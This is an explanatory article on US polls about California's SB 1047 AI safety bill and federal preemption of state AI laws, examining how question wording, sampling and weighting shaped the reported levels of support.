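# US polls on specific AI legislation: California's SB 1047 and federal preemption of state AI laws

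## The two proposals and how a poll on a bill is made

Since 2024, pollsters have asked Americans about two proposals on artificial intelligence (AI). One was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The other is federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. At least seven surveys covered SB 1047 in 2024 and found support ranging from 28% to about 80%. Surveys on preemption began in May 2025 and have generally found more opposition than support. Groups with a stake in the result paid for most of the polls on both subjects.

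### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have covered companies that did business in California, wherever they were based, if they trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model.

Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks and file a statement that it had taken reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked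 each developer's compliance every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and employees who reported safety problems would have had legal protection.

The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, all advocacy or research groups. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Wiener described it as a light-touch safety bill. Critics found its language vague and feared that it would entrench the largest companies and hurt small ones. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it.

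The state Senate passed a first version 32–1 on 21 May. On 15 August Wiener amended it substantially in response to industry advice, removing the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

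SB 1047 changed in August, so respondents in July and September were judging somewhat different bills. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians on 9 July. Its questionnaire, in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*, included an item on the Frontier Model Division, which was removed from the bill five weeks later.

### Federal preemption

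The following year, Congress considered a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 May 2025 as a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Its supporters, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted consistency across the country and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general objected. A compromise in the Senate to shorten the moratorium to five years failed, and on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to strike the clause.

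By November Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. Also in November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, 2026). He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

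Trump's executive order, which is not a statute, works through lawsuits and funding. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. States kept regulating AI in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

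The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It targeted laws on how companies develop models. Examples cited by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video.

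On 23 July the two introduced one part of that framework as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Much of the bill resembles SB 1047. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. States could no longer place new obligations of these kinds on developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the state laws the bill is meant to preempt, including California's SB 53, the narrower safety law the state adopted after the veto. According to the summary, the bill would leave in place generally applicable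 laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on what states themselves buy and use.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan outlined a revised version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought that it "might have a shot", and said the same of a new rival, the SAFE AI Act. The Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass early in 2027. As of the end of November, Congress had not enacted any preemption of state AI laws.

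A pollster who asks about "preemption" could therefore mean a ten-year freeze on state laws with nothing to replace them, a national standard that displaces state rules on a few subjects, or a federal minimum that states may exceed. Someone could reject the 2025 moratorium and welcome Trahan's federal minimum without contradiction.

### From a bill to a percentage

The pollster first decides whether to measure the opinion of all adults, registered voters or likely voters, meaning the registered voters the pollster expects to turn out. In the textbook method, the pollster then draws a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Many polls instead use an online panel, a pool of people who take surveys on the web. Panel members are often volunteers, and they may differ from other people in ways that are hard to measure. AIPI used web panels in July 2024.

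Next the pollster writes the questions, describing the bill, perhaps adding arguments, and choosing which answers to offer. After collecting the answers, the pollster weights them. If graduates make up half the sample but only 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a response and everyone else's as 1.3. AIPI weighted its July sample by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result. It published a topline, the overall percentage for each answer, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by group (here Democrats, independents and Republicans). A group that pays for a poll can choose not to publish an unwelcome result, so some polls on a bill may be unpublished.

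A poll's description of a bill affects answers more when the bill is obscure. Voters have usually heard of a candidate for governor, and many hold a settled view on abortion or taxes. Few follow a state bill on training AI models, so most respondents probably learned what SB 1047 was from the question itself and were reacting to its description. Support can also vary between questions in the same survey. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the legislation after reading a description and arguments from both sides, but 47% of the same respondents said their representatives should vote for it.

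### Bare, two-sided and leading questions

In the simplest type of question, the pollster describes what the bill would do and asks for a view. Keeping that description neutral is harder than it looks, even when it includes no arguments. One AIPI item asked about a provision to "require safety measures for advanced AI models to prevent hazardous capabilities", which mentions a benefit but no drawback.

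A two-sided question adds arguments for and against the bill, as AIPI's opening question did. AIPI first described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions. It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' reply that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would drive companies out of California. Respondents also read that the law might hit small developers hardest, but AIPI did not tell them about the $100 million threshold, the sponsors' standard answer to that worry. The omission probably lost the bill some support, and the mention of weapons probably gained it some. Even in a two-sided question, the pollster chooses which arguments to include and how strongly to word them.

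The wording of a leading question pushes people towards one answer. Two examples that could pass as questions about SB 1047 are "Should California stop reckless companies from building AI that could kill thousands?" and "Should officials in Sacramento be able to strangle the state's most successful industry?" The answers would reveal little about what voters think of the bill.

Critics of such a survey often call it a push poll. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, reserves that term for negative campaigning disguised as a survey, in which callers try to spread a message to as many voters as possible and have little or no interest in recording or analysing the answers. The association distinguishes this from message testing, in which campaigns read harsh arguments to an ordinary sample to find out which ones work. Message testing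 is real research even when the arguments are one-sided. A survey of 1,000 people with published results is not a push poll in the strict sense, though it may be badly slanted.

### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters publish a margin of error with their results, and readers tend to take it as a grade for the whole poll. It covers only the chance involved in drawing a sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin on a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) is

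1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters generally quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,000 respondents, it is ±3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 3.1 points of the true one.

AIPI's July poll had 1,000 respondents and a reported margin of error of ±5.2 points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The most likely reason for the difference is weighting, which counts some answers more than others. The result then depends more heavily on fewer people, which increases random error. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. Because variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, AIPI's figure implies a design effect of (5.2 / 3.1)², or about 2.81. Dividing 1,000 by 2.81 gives an effective sample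 size of about 355, meaning the poll was roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 355 people.

A design effect of 2.8 is large. A common approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish puts the design effect at the average of the squared weights when the weights average 1. The weights of 0.7 and 1.3 for graduates and everyone else give only 1.09. A sample with two groups would reach 2.8 if a fifth of it stood for nearly three quarters of the population. If AIPI's margin follows the usual formula, its panel must have needed a lot of correction.

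The California Chamber of Commerce's own poll on SB 1047 had 1,005 respondents and a reported margin of error of ±3.09 percentage points, exactly what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample of that size. Either the Chamber's pollster did not weight the answers, or the stated margin leaves out the effect of weighting. The Chamber's margin is much the smaller of the two, but the difference may come from what each pollster included in the calculation, so it doesn't necessarily mean the Chamber's poll is better. Neither margin accounts for errors from an unrepresentative panel or a slanted question.

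Results for subgroups (crosstabs) have larger margins of error than results for the full sample (toplines). If Republicans make up a quarter of a sample of 1,000, the simple formula gives a margin of ±6.2 points for them, and a design effect of 2.8 widens it to about ±10. An eight-point gap between Republicans and independents in such a poll could easily be due to chance.

Support for the bill was 59% in AIPI's July poll and 28% in the Chamber's. If both polls' stated margins of error are right, chance could explain a difference of about six points between them, but not one of 31.

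## Polls from supporters of SB 1047

### David Binder Research, May 2024

The earliest poll came in May 2024, while the bill was still in the state Senate. According to The American Prospect, a political magazine, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned it. David Binder Research, a firm that polls for campaigns, companies and advocacy groups, interviewed 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May. The firm chose them by voting history and reached them by phone, email and text message, in English or Spanish. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) puts support at 77%, including 55% strongly in favour, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The bill had the support of 82% of Democrats, 73% of independents and 73% of Republicans.

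Interviewers described the proposal without giving its bill number or any arguments against it. They said companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as a power grid failure or a biological weapon, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. This is a fair account of the bill's core, but it leaves out most of what opponents disliked, including the new state office, the penalty of perjury and the cost of compliance. Few people will object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, so the 77% mostly measures agreement with a principle. Support rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

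The sample was probably better than the question, because it came from a voter file, which lists nearly everyone who could vote.

The bill's backers later cited the figure as support for the bill itself. On 18 September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) described the result as 77% of California voters "favoring the bill", which Wiener had substantially amended by then. *AI policy flame wars*, an AI Political Pulse newsletter article from that summer, reported the result more exactly, as support for "the kinds of regulations proposed in SB-1047".

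### The AI Policy Institute's July poll

AIPI's survey of 9 July named the bill and gave arguments from both sides. Support was 59%, 18 points lower than in May, with 20% opposed and 22% not sure. AIPI released the poll jointly with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute published the breakdown by party, in which Democrats favoured the bill by 71% to 10%, independents by 51% to 24%, and Republicans by 44% to 33%. If Republicans made up a quarter of the sample, the margin of error on their 11-point lead is about ±18 points, so the poll can't show that more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it.

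The gap between Democrats and Republicans was nine points in Binder's poll and 27 in AIPI's. Different samples may explain some of that, but the party gap was also wider within AIPI's poll when respondents heard both sides. Asked only whether they supported the bill's safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities", 66% of Republicans said yes, 22 points more than had backed the bill after hearing both sides. Among Democrats the difference was 12 points. The opposing arguments, about red tape and companies leaving California, are familiar Republican themes and may have reduced support more among Republicans. The comparison is imperfect, because someone can like a provision and still dislike the bill.

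Support also varied by provision. More than 70% of respondents supported cybersecurity protections and an emergency shutdown, but only 53% supported the Frontier Model Division and 54% a public cloud computing platform. About a third were unsure about each of the last two.

Support varied little by age in the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) crosstabs, staying between 56% and 60% in all three age groups. AIPI drew attention to the 64% support among people who work in tech, compared with 58% among everyone else. That six-point gap is too small to mean much, because tech workers are unlikely to have been a large part of a sample of 1,000. Tech workers' answers were also inconsistent, since 64% wanted Newsom to sign the bill if it passed but only 46% wanted their legislators to vote for it.

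### How firm the support was

The same survey gives some idea of how strongly people held their views. Support shrank as the questions moved from the bill in general to what politicians should do about it:

| AIPI, 9 July 2024 | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the legislation? | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Should Newsom sign it if it passes? | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Should your representatives vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% |

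Opposition also shrank, so supporters still outnumbered opponents by roughly three to one or more throughout. The share of respondents who took neither side grew. AIPI repeated both sides' arguments immediately before asking how legislators should vote, so these respondents had not simply forgotten them. Many may have liked the sound of the bill but felt they didn't know enough to tell a politician how to vote.

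When asked how a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. The first two figures may be too high, since people who have just spent ten minutes on AI regulation are likely to overrate how much it will matter to them on election day.

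When AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, 60% chose "just right" and 25% "not aggressive enough". AIPI reported no "not sure" answers to this question, although 38% of the same people had been unsure how their representatives should vote. The 60% figure is less firm than it looks, because without a "not sure" option, people with no opinion can easily choose the middle one.

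### AIPI's mission and its press releases

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open about wanting these results. *New Poll*, its press release on the July survey, describes AIPI's core mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act.

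The numbers may still be accurate. The published July questionnaire includes answers that were awkward for the bill's supporters, such as those on how legislators should vote. An unaffiliated Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that AIPI's question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", though the choice of arguments is debatable.

The slant is clearer in AIPI's press release, which called 59% support an "overwhelming majority". It said support was "even higher" among Democrats and independents, but support among independents was 51%, below the overall figure. It left out Republicans' 44% support for the bill but quoted their 66% support for safety measures. It also reported 73% support for making companies test large models, but in the questionnaire 67% supported testing and 73% supported emergency shutdown. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity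 of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) likewise describes the 59% as "broad and overwhelming support". The toplines of AIPI's polls are a better guide to the results than its summaries.

### The August polls and the apparent rise

AIPI surveyed another 1,000 California voters online on 4 and 5 August, with a margin of error of ±4.9 points. AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, the press release, reports 65% in support and 25% opposed. By then the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was asking for changes to the bill, and AIPI put several of them to respondents:

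| Issue | Preferred the stricter option | Preferred the looser option |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bill as it is, or make it less strict | 55% | 23% |
| Enforce safety standards before any harm, or hold companies liable only afterwards | 69% | 17% |
| Broad whistleblower protections that cover contractors, or narrow ones for direct employees | 69% | 17% |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division, or remove it | 56% | 16% |
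| Bar companies from redacting their published safety protocols, or allow it | 51% | 25% |

AIPI concluded that Californians opposed "attempts to water it down". The answers lean that way, but they concern technical choices that most respondents had probably never considered. On the general question, AIPI also attached a reason to each option. Choosing no changes meant agreeing that AI is increasingly powerful and calls for "a safety first approach", which is easy to accept without a view on any amendment. Ten days later Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. AIPI's next poll shows no sign that voters were attached to it. Support in late August was 70%, according to The American Prospect.

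Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% in late August, which looks like a bill gaining support as people heard more about it. The first increase could be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For July and early August that is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, and support rose by 6. The rise from July to late August was 11 points, also with a margin of about 7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

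A closer look at July and early August makes a change of opinion less convincing:

| | 9 July | 4–5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 59% | 65% |
| Oppose the bill | 20% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% | about 10% |
| Democrats in support | 71% | 72% |
| Independents in support | 51% | 62% |
| Republicans in support | 44% | 57% |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 57% | 70% |
| Agree more with opponents' arguments | 16% | 16% |
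| Support required safety measures | 74% | 83% |
| Support cybersecurity rules | 73% | 83% |
| Support emergency shutdown | 73% | 82% |
| Support liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 80% |

Opposition rose almost as much as support between July and August, so the bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. Among people who took a side, support slipped from 75% to 72%. The main change was that the undecided share halved. Support for four separate provisions also rose by nine or ten points each in less than a month, although the bill had not changed. Such similar increases suggest that AIPI ran the survey differently, perhaps with other answer options or a different group of participants. AIPI's questionnaire described the July sample as California "respondents", while its August release referred to "voters", who may be readier to give an opinion. The August release doesn't give the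 wording of the main question or the share who were not sure, so it doesn't show whether the survey method changed.

Agreement with the supporters' arguments rose by 13 points, while agreement with the opponents' arguments did not change. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so it is some evidence of a real shift. The gains among Republicans and independents are weaker evidence, because the margin of error for a change between samples is about 14 points for a group that makes up a quarter of each.

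The late August figure is also hard to compare with July's because Wiener had amended the bill on 15 August. The opening sentence of AIPI's late August question, as quoted by The American Prospect, is the same as July's, so respondents who relied on it would not have known that the bill had changed. If the amendments won people over, they probably did so through news coverage, which was growing in the last weeks before the vote. Support may well have risen over the summer, but AIPI's figures are a poor measure of how much.

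### The September polls

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor, commissioned a national poll from the survey company YouGov, which interviewed 1,136 registered voters online from 11 to 13 September. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) contains the questions and toplines. YouGov described the bill in almost the same words as Binder had in May, again without opposing arguments, and added that the bill could have national effects because so many AI companies are based in California. The poll found 78% in support, 12% opposed and 10% not sure. This was within a point of Binder's result four months earlier, even though the two polls sampled different populations, which suggests that the description largely shaped the answers.

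The 80% in the press release's headline comes from the next question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. YouGov reported no "not sure" answers, and the result was 80% to 20%. Support was two points higher than on the previous question, and opposition was eight points higher. If nobody who had already taken a side switched, most of the undecided chose rejection when they had to pick. The release also describes the support as bipartisan, but the toplines have no breakdown by party. Most respondents lived outside California and could not vote for or against Newsom.

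YouGov's sample needed much less weighting than AIPI's. The published spread of its weights implies a design effect of about 1.14, compared with 2.8 for AIPI in July. YouGov's margin of error of ±3.1 points includes the effect of weighting.

The same press release cites 75% support for SB 1047 among Latino voters in California. The figure comes from a September poll for the Latino Community Foundation, which also backed the bill. BSP Research interviewed 902 voters online and by phone, in English or Spanish, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points, and two charitable foundations paid for the work. The Latino Community Foundation's (2024) own announcement did not mention SB 1047, but reported that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Among Latino respondents to AIPI's July poll, 60% supported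 SB 1047 and 38% said a representative's support for it would make them more likely to vote for that person. AIPI's Latino subgroup was small, but the gap of about 40 points on the voting question is too wide for sampling error to explain. It is much easier to favour a candidate who wants AI to be safe than one who backs a particular bill, especially after hearing the case against it.

The California Elections and Policy Poll seems to be the only survey on SB 1047 by name from pollsters with no evident stake in the bill. Political scientists at the University of Southern California, California State University, Long Beach, and Cal Poly Pomona surveyed 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September, mostly about that year's elections, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Hetrick (2024), in *Poll*, reported that 56.9% supported the bill, 14.7% opposed it and 28.4% did neither. Support was close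 to AIPI's July figure and about 20 points below Binder's and YouGov's. Hetrick summarised the bill as requiring developers of advanced AI to "adopt safety measures". If the pollsters described it similarly, respondents heard about a benefit and no drawback, but they also heard nothing about biological weapons.

After the veto, an article in The Guardian said that six statewide polls with arguments for and against the bill had shown strong majorities in favour, "which rose over time". Binder's main question had no arguments against the bill, so it does not belong in such a count. Support rose across AIPI's three summer polls but did not keep rising in September, when the university researchers found 57% support. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) reports a September poll that AIPI ran with an opponent of the bill. The ratio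 of supporters to opponents was slightly lower than the three to one AIPI had found in July.

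## The Chamber of Commerce poll and the poll written by both sides

Only one of the 2024 polls on SB 1047 found more opposition than support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned it from the polling firm Bold Decision. The firm interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August. In the poll, 28% supported the bill (11% strongly), 46% opposed it (21% strongly) and 26% were neutral.

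On 4 and 5 August, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had found 65% in support and 25% opposed. The bill's text did not change between the two polls, and opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in a week, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two pollsters asked about it.

### What respondents read first

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists five questions in order. The first two were neutral. Asked how much they had heard about AI recently, 42% of respondents said a lot and 45% said some. Views of AI were 33% positive, 26% negative and 37% neutral.

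The third question opened with arguments for the AI industry. Respondents read that California had long led the world in technology, that many people believe AI will benefit everyday consumers, and that experts estimate it could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Bold Decision then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was "very" or "somewhat" important. The question didn't name the experts. The jobs figure is hard to believe, because California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time and 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60%.

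Just before the question on SB 1047, respondents had read about millions of new jobs, and most had agreed that California should lead. They then read that the bill might drive companies away, and Bold Decision asked them to answer "given everything you just read".

### The Chamber's question and the text of the bill

Bold Decision told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that, according to some, such burdensome regulations could push companies, investment and jobs out of the state or the country. The question gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention safety testing or catastrophic harm, so anyone who relied on it could not have known what the bill was for.

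The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) did include the agency, a Frontier Model Division under a five-member board. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published reports of safety incidents, issued guidance and charged fees. By 2027 it would also have issued regulations on how much computing power brought a model under the law. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and had to "consider" the division's guidance, but the division would not have decided how they built their models.

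The stated size of the fines was roughly right. For a first violation, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But the bill covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so the companies exposed to such fines were not small.

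One gap in the July text gives the Chamber's wording a little support. The text also covered companies that fine-tuned a large model (adapted it with further training) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, with no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million. Most small startups couldn't have afforded that, but falling prices could have brought smaller companies under the law. Wiener's August amendments closed the gap with a $10 million minimum. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), written about the amended bill, calls the claim that it directly applied to small businesses, startups and academics potentially the most widespread misrepresentation.

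The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" has less basis. The division could advise the attorney general about possible violations, but the attorney general would have had to sue, and a court would have set any penalty. The attorney general could, however, have sought a fine for a violation that harmed nobody. Brookings calls the removal of that power the most significant of the later amendments. After that change, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

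Opponents did warn that companies would leave California, and AIPI had included a version of that warning in July. The prediction is doubtful because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea was nonsense.

### The dispute over the poll

The Chamber publicised its result shortly before the final votes in the legislature. According to The American Prospect, the poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the full results later that day. By then Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, though a board with narrower duties remained.

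Wiener called the question the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the question was "really badly biased" and that opposition of only 46% was surprising. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and pointed out that even leading questions had not produced a majority against the bill.

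Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties that could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the July text mentions startups only in a finding that they should have access to computing power, and it doesn't contain the word "bureaucrats".

The Chamber's survey was a push poll in the loose sense, because its question was leading, but not in the strict sense, because it had only about 1,000 respondents and its results were published. It could also have served as message testing, although pollsters testing messages usually ask for people's views both before and after the arguments, and Bold Decision published no earlier question on the bill. The Chamber's real fault was presenting the answers as a measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047.

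Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, summarised the results as showing that likely voters had "great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five published questions asked about that. The concern came from the text that Bold Decision had given respondents to read.

The bill's sponsors commissioned one-sided questions from David Binder Research and YouGov. These questions matched the bill's contents much more closely than the Chamber's question did, but they were no better as tests of how the bill would fare in a debate.

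### The poll that AIPI wrote with a critic

In September AIPI tried to settle the argument over wording by writing a poll with an opponent of the bill. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, developed the questions with Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Ball favoured developing AI and was wary of regulating it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research that people who disagree design together so that neither can blame the method afterwards.

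AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through web panels on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. That implies a design effect of about 1.3, compared with 2.8 for AIPI's July poll, so this sample probably needed less correction.

The first question gave the bill's full name and described it as requiring developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify their compliance. A new state board would regulate the models, and the attorney general could bring civil actions. Respondents read that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. They also read supporters' reply that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that California had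 to make sure developers took precautions.

Support for the bill was 62% and opposition 25%. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. In July, when AIPI's opposing arguments were about red tape and companies leaving the state, only 44% of Republicans supported it. The difference may be because open source is a less familiar partisan theme, but a nine-point change in groups this small could also be due to chance.

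Ball really held this objection. In a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, he said it was very hard to see how the law could be compatible with open-source versions of much more capable systems. The objection is also difficult to convey in a survey. Unlike a warning about lost jobs, it needs explaining, and the question didn't say that open-source models are ones anyone can download and modify, which many respondents probably didn't know. The supporters' case also came last, just before respondents answered, whereas in July the opponents' case had come last.

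The bill's lead shrank in a second question, on whose arguments respondents agreed with more, where supporters led by 54% to 28%. This time the opponents also argued that laws should deal with current harms and that national government should handle long-term risks. Democrats sided with supporters by 61% to 24% and Republicans by 46% to 35%.

Another question named people and groups on each side. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union. Critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, along with academics, startups and investors. This time 48% sided with supporters and 33% with critics, with 19% unsure, a smaller lead than in the previous question. The share siding with supporters was 11 points lower among Democrats and one point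 higher among Republicans. The names are a likely reason, since Pelosi and Breed are Democrats and Musk was by then backing Donald Trump. But this question also had new arguments, with critics warning of burdensome regulation, vague language and harm to startups. These were close to the Chamber's case, and the bill still led by 15 points.

AIPI also asked whether people worried more about criminals and other bad actors using AI or about power concentrating in large technology companies and closed models. Malicious use was the greater worry for 54% of voters, while 31% chose concentration of power, which was the main argument against the bill in the first question.

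The AI Policy Institute's press release doesn't quote Ball or explain how the two sides settled their disagreements. In an essay written after the veto and quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Ball wrote that "given public sentiment about AI", safety campaigners might find it easiest to join a broader anti-AI movement. Ball evidently thought many voters were wary of AI, though the remark was not about the poll.

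Joint wording removed one source of bias, but AIPI still ran the survey and wrote the press release, and Ball was a single critic who did not speak for the Chamber. The panels may have been unrepresentative in ways that weighting did not correct. The university researchers' poll later that month, which found 57% in support, is a partial check. Most respondents in the joint poll probably still learned about SB 1047 from the question. The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 15 within one survey, which suggests that many had no firm view.

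### Why support differed by 34 points

Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in the Chamber's. Chance could explain a difference of about five points. The rest could come from any of several differences between the surveys:

| | Chamber, 9–12 August | AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the bill | New agency, fines on small startups | Safety protocols, audits, new board, civil actions |
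| Arguments for | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, need for precautions |
| Arguments against | Companies, investment and jobs leaving | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI |
| Preceding material | AI could bring 11 million jobs | None reported |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 26% (neutral) | 13% |

The different answer options probably explain the least of the gap between the two polls. Bold Decision offered a "neutral" option, but among respondents who took a side, 38% supported the bill in the Chamber's poll and 71% in the joint one, still a 33-point gap. The neutral option would explain much of the gap only if far more supporters than opponents of the bill chose it.

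Warnings about business are not enough to explain the result either. AIPI's July question, published by the Future of Life Institute, included the claims that companies would leave and that small developers would suffer most, and 59% still supported the bill. Those respondents had also read what the bill was meant to prevent. The more likely causes are therefore the Chamber's description of the bill and the lack of any argument in favour.

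The polls can't show how much each of these contributed, because the pollsters changed all of them at once. They also surveyed different samples five weeks apart, and Wiener amended the bill in between. Some of the effects may depend on each other. For example, a warning about lost jobs may have more effect on someone who has just read that AI could create 11 million jobs.

A pollster could separate the effects by splitting one sample at random and changing a single element for one half, such as the words "small startup companies". Two groups of 500 would be enough to detect a difference of about six points, if the answers needed little weighting.

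### Should California or Washington regulate AI?

Both surveys also asked which level of government should regulate AI, and the answers again appear to conflict. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, 25% said the state level, and 24% were unsure. Rosenblatt concluded that Californians wanted the federal government rather than the state to set AI policy. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% said only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws that would deter innovation.

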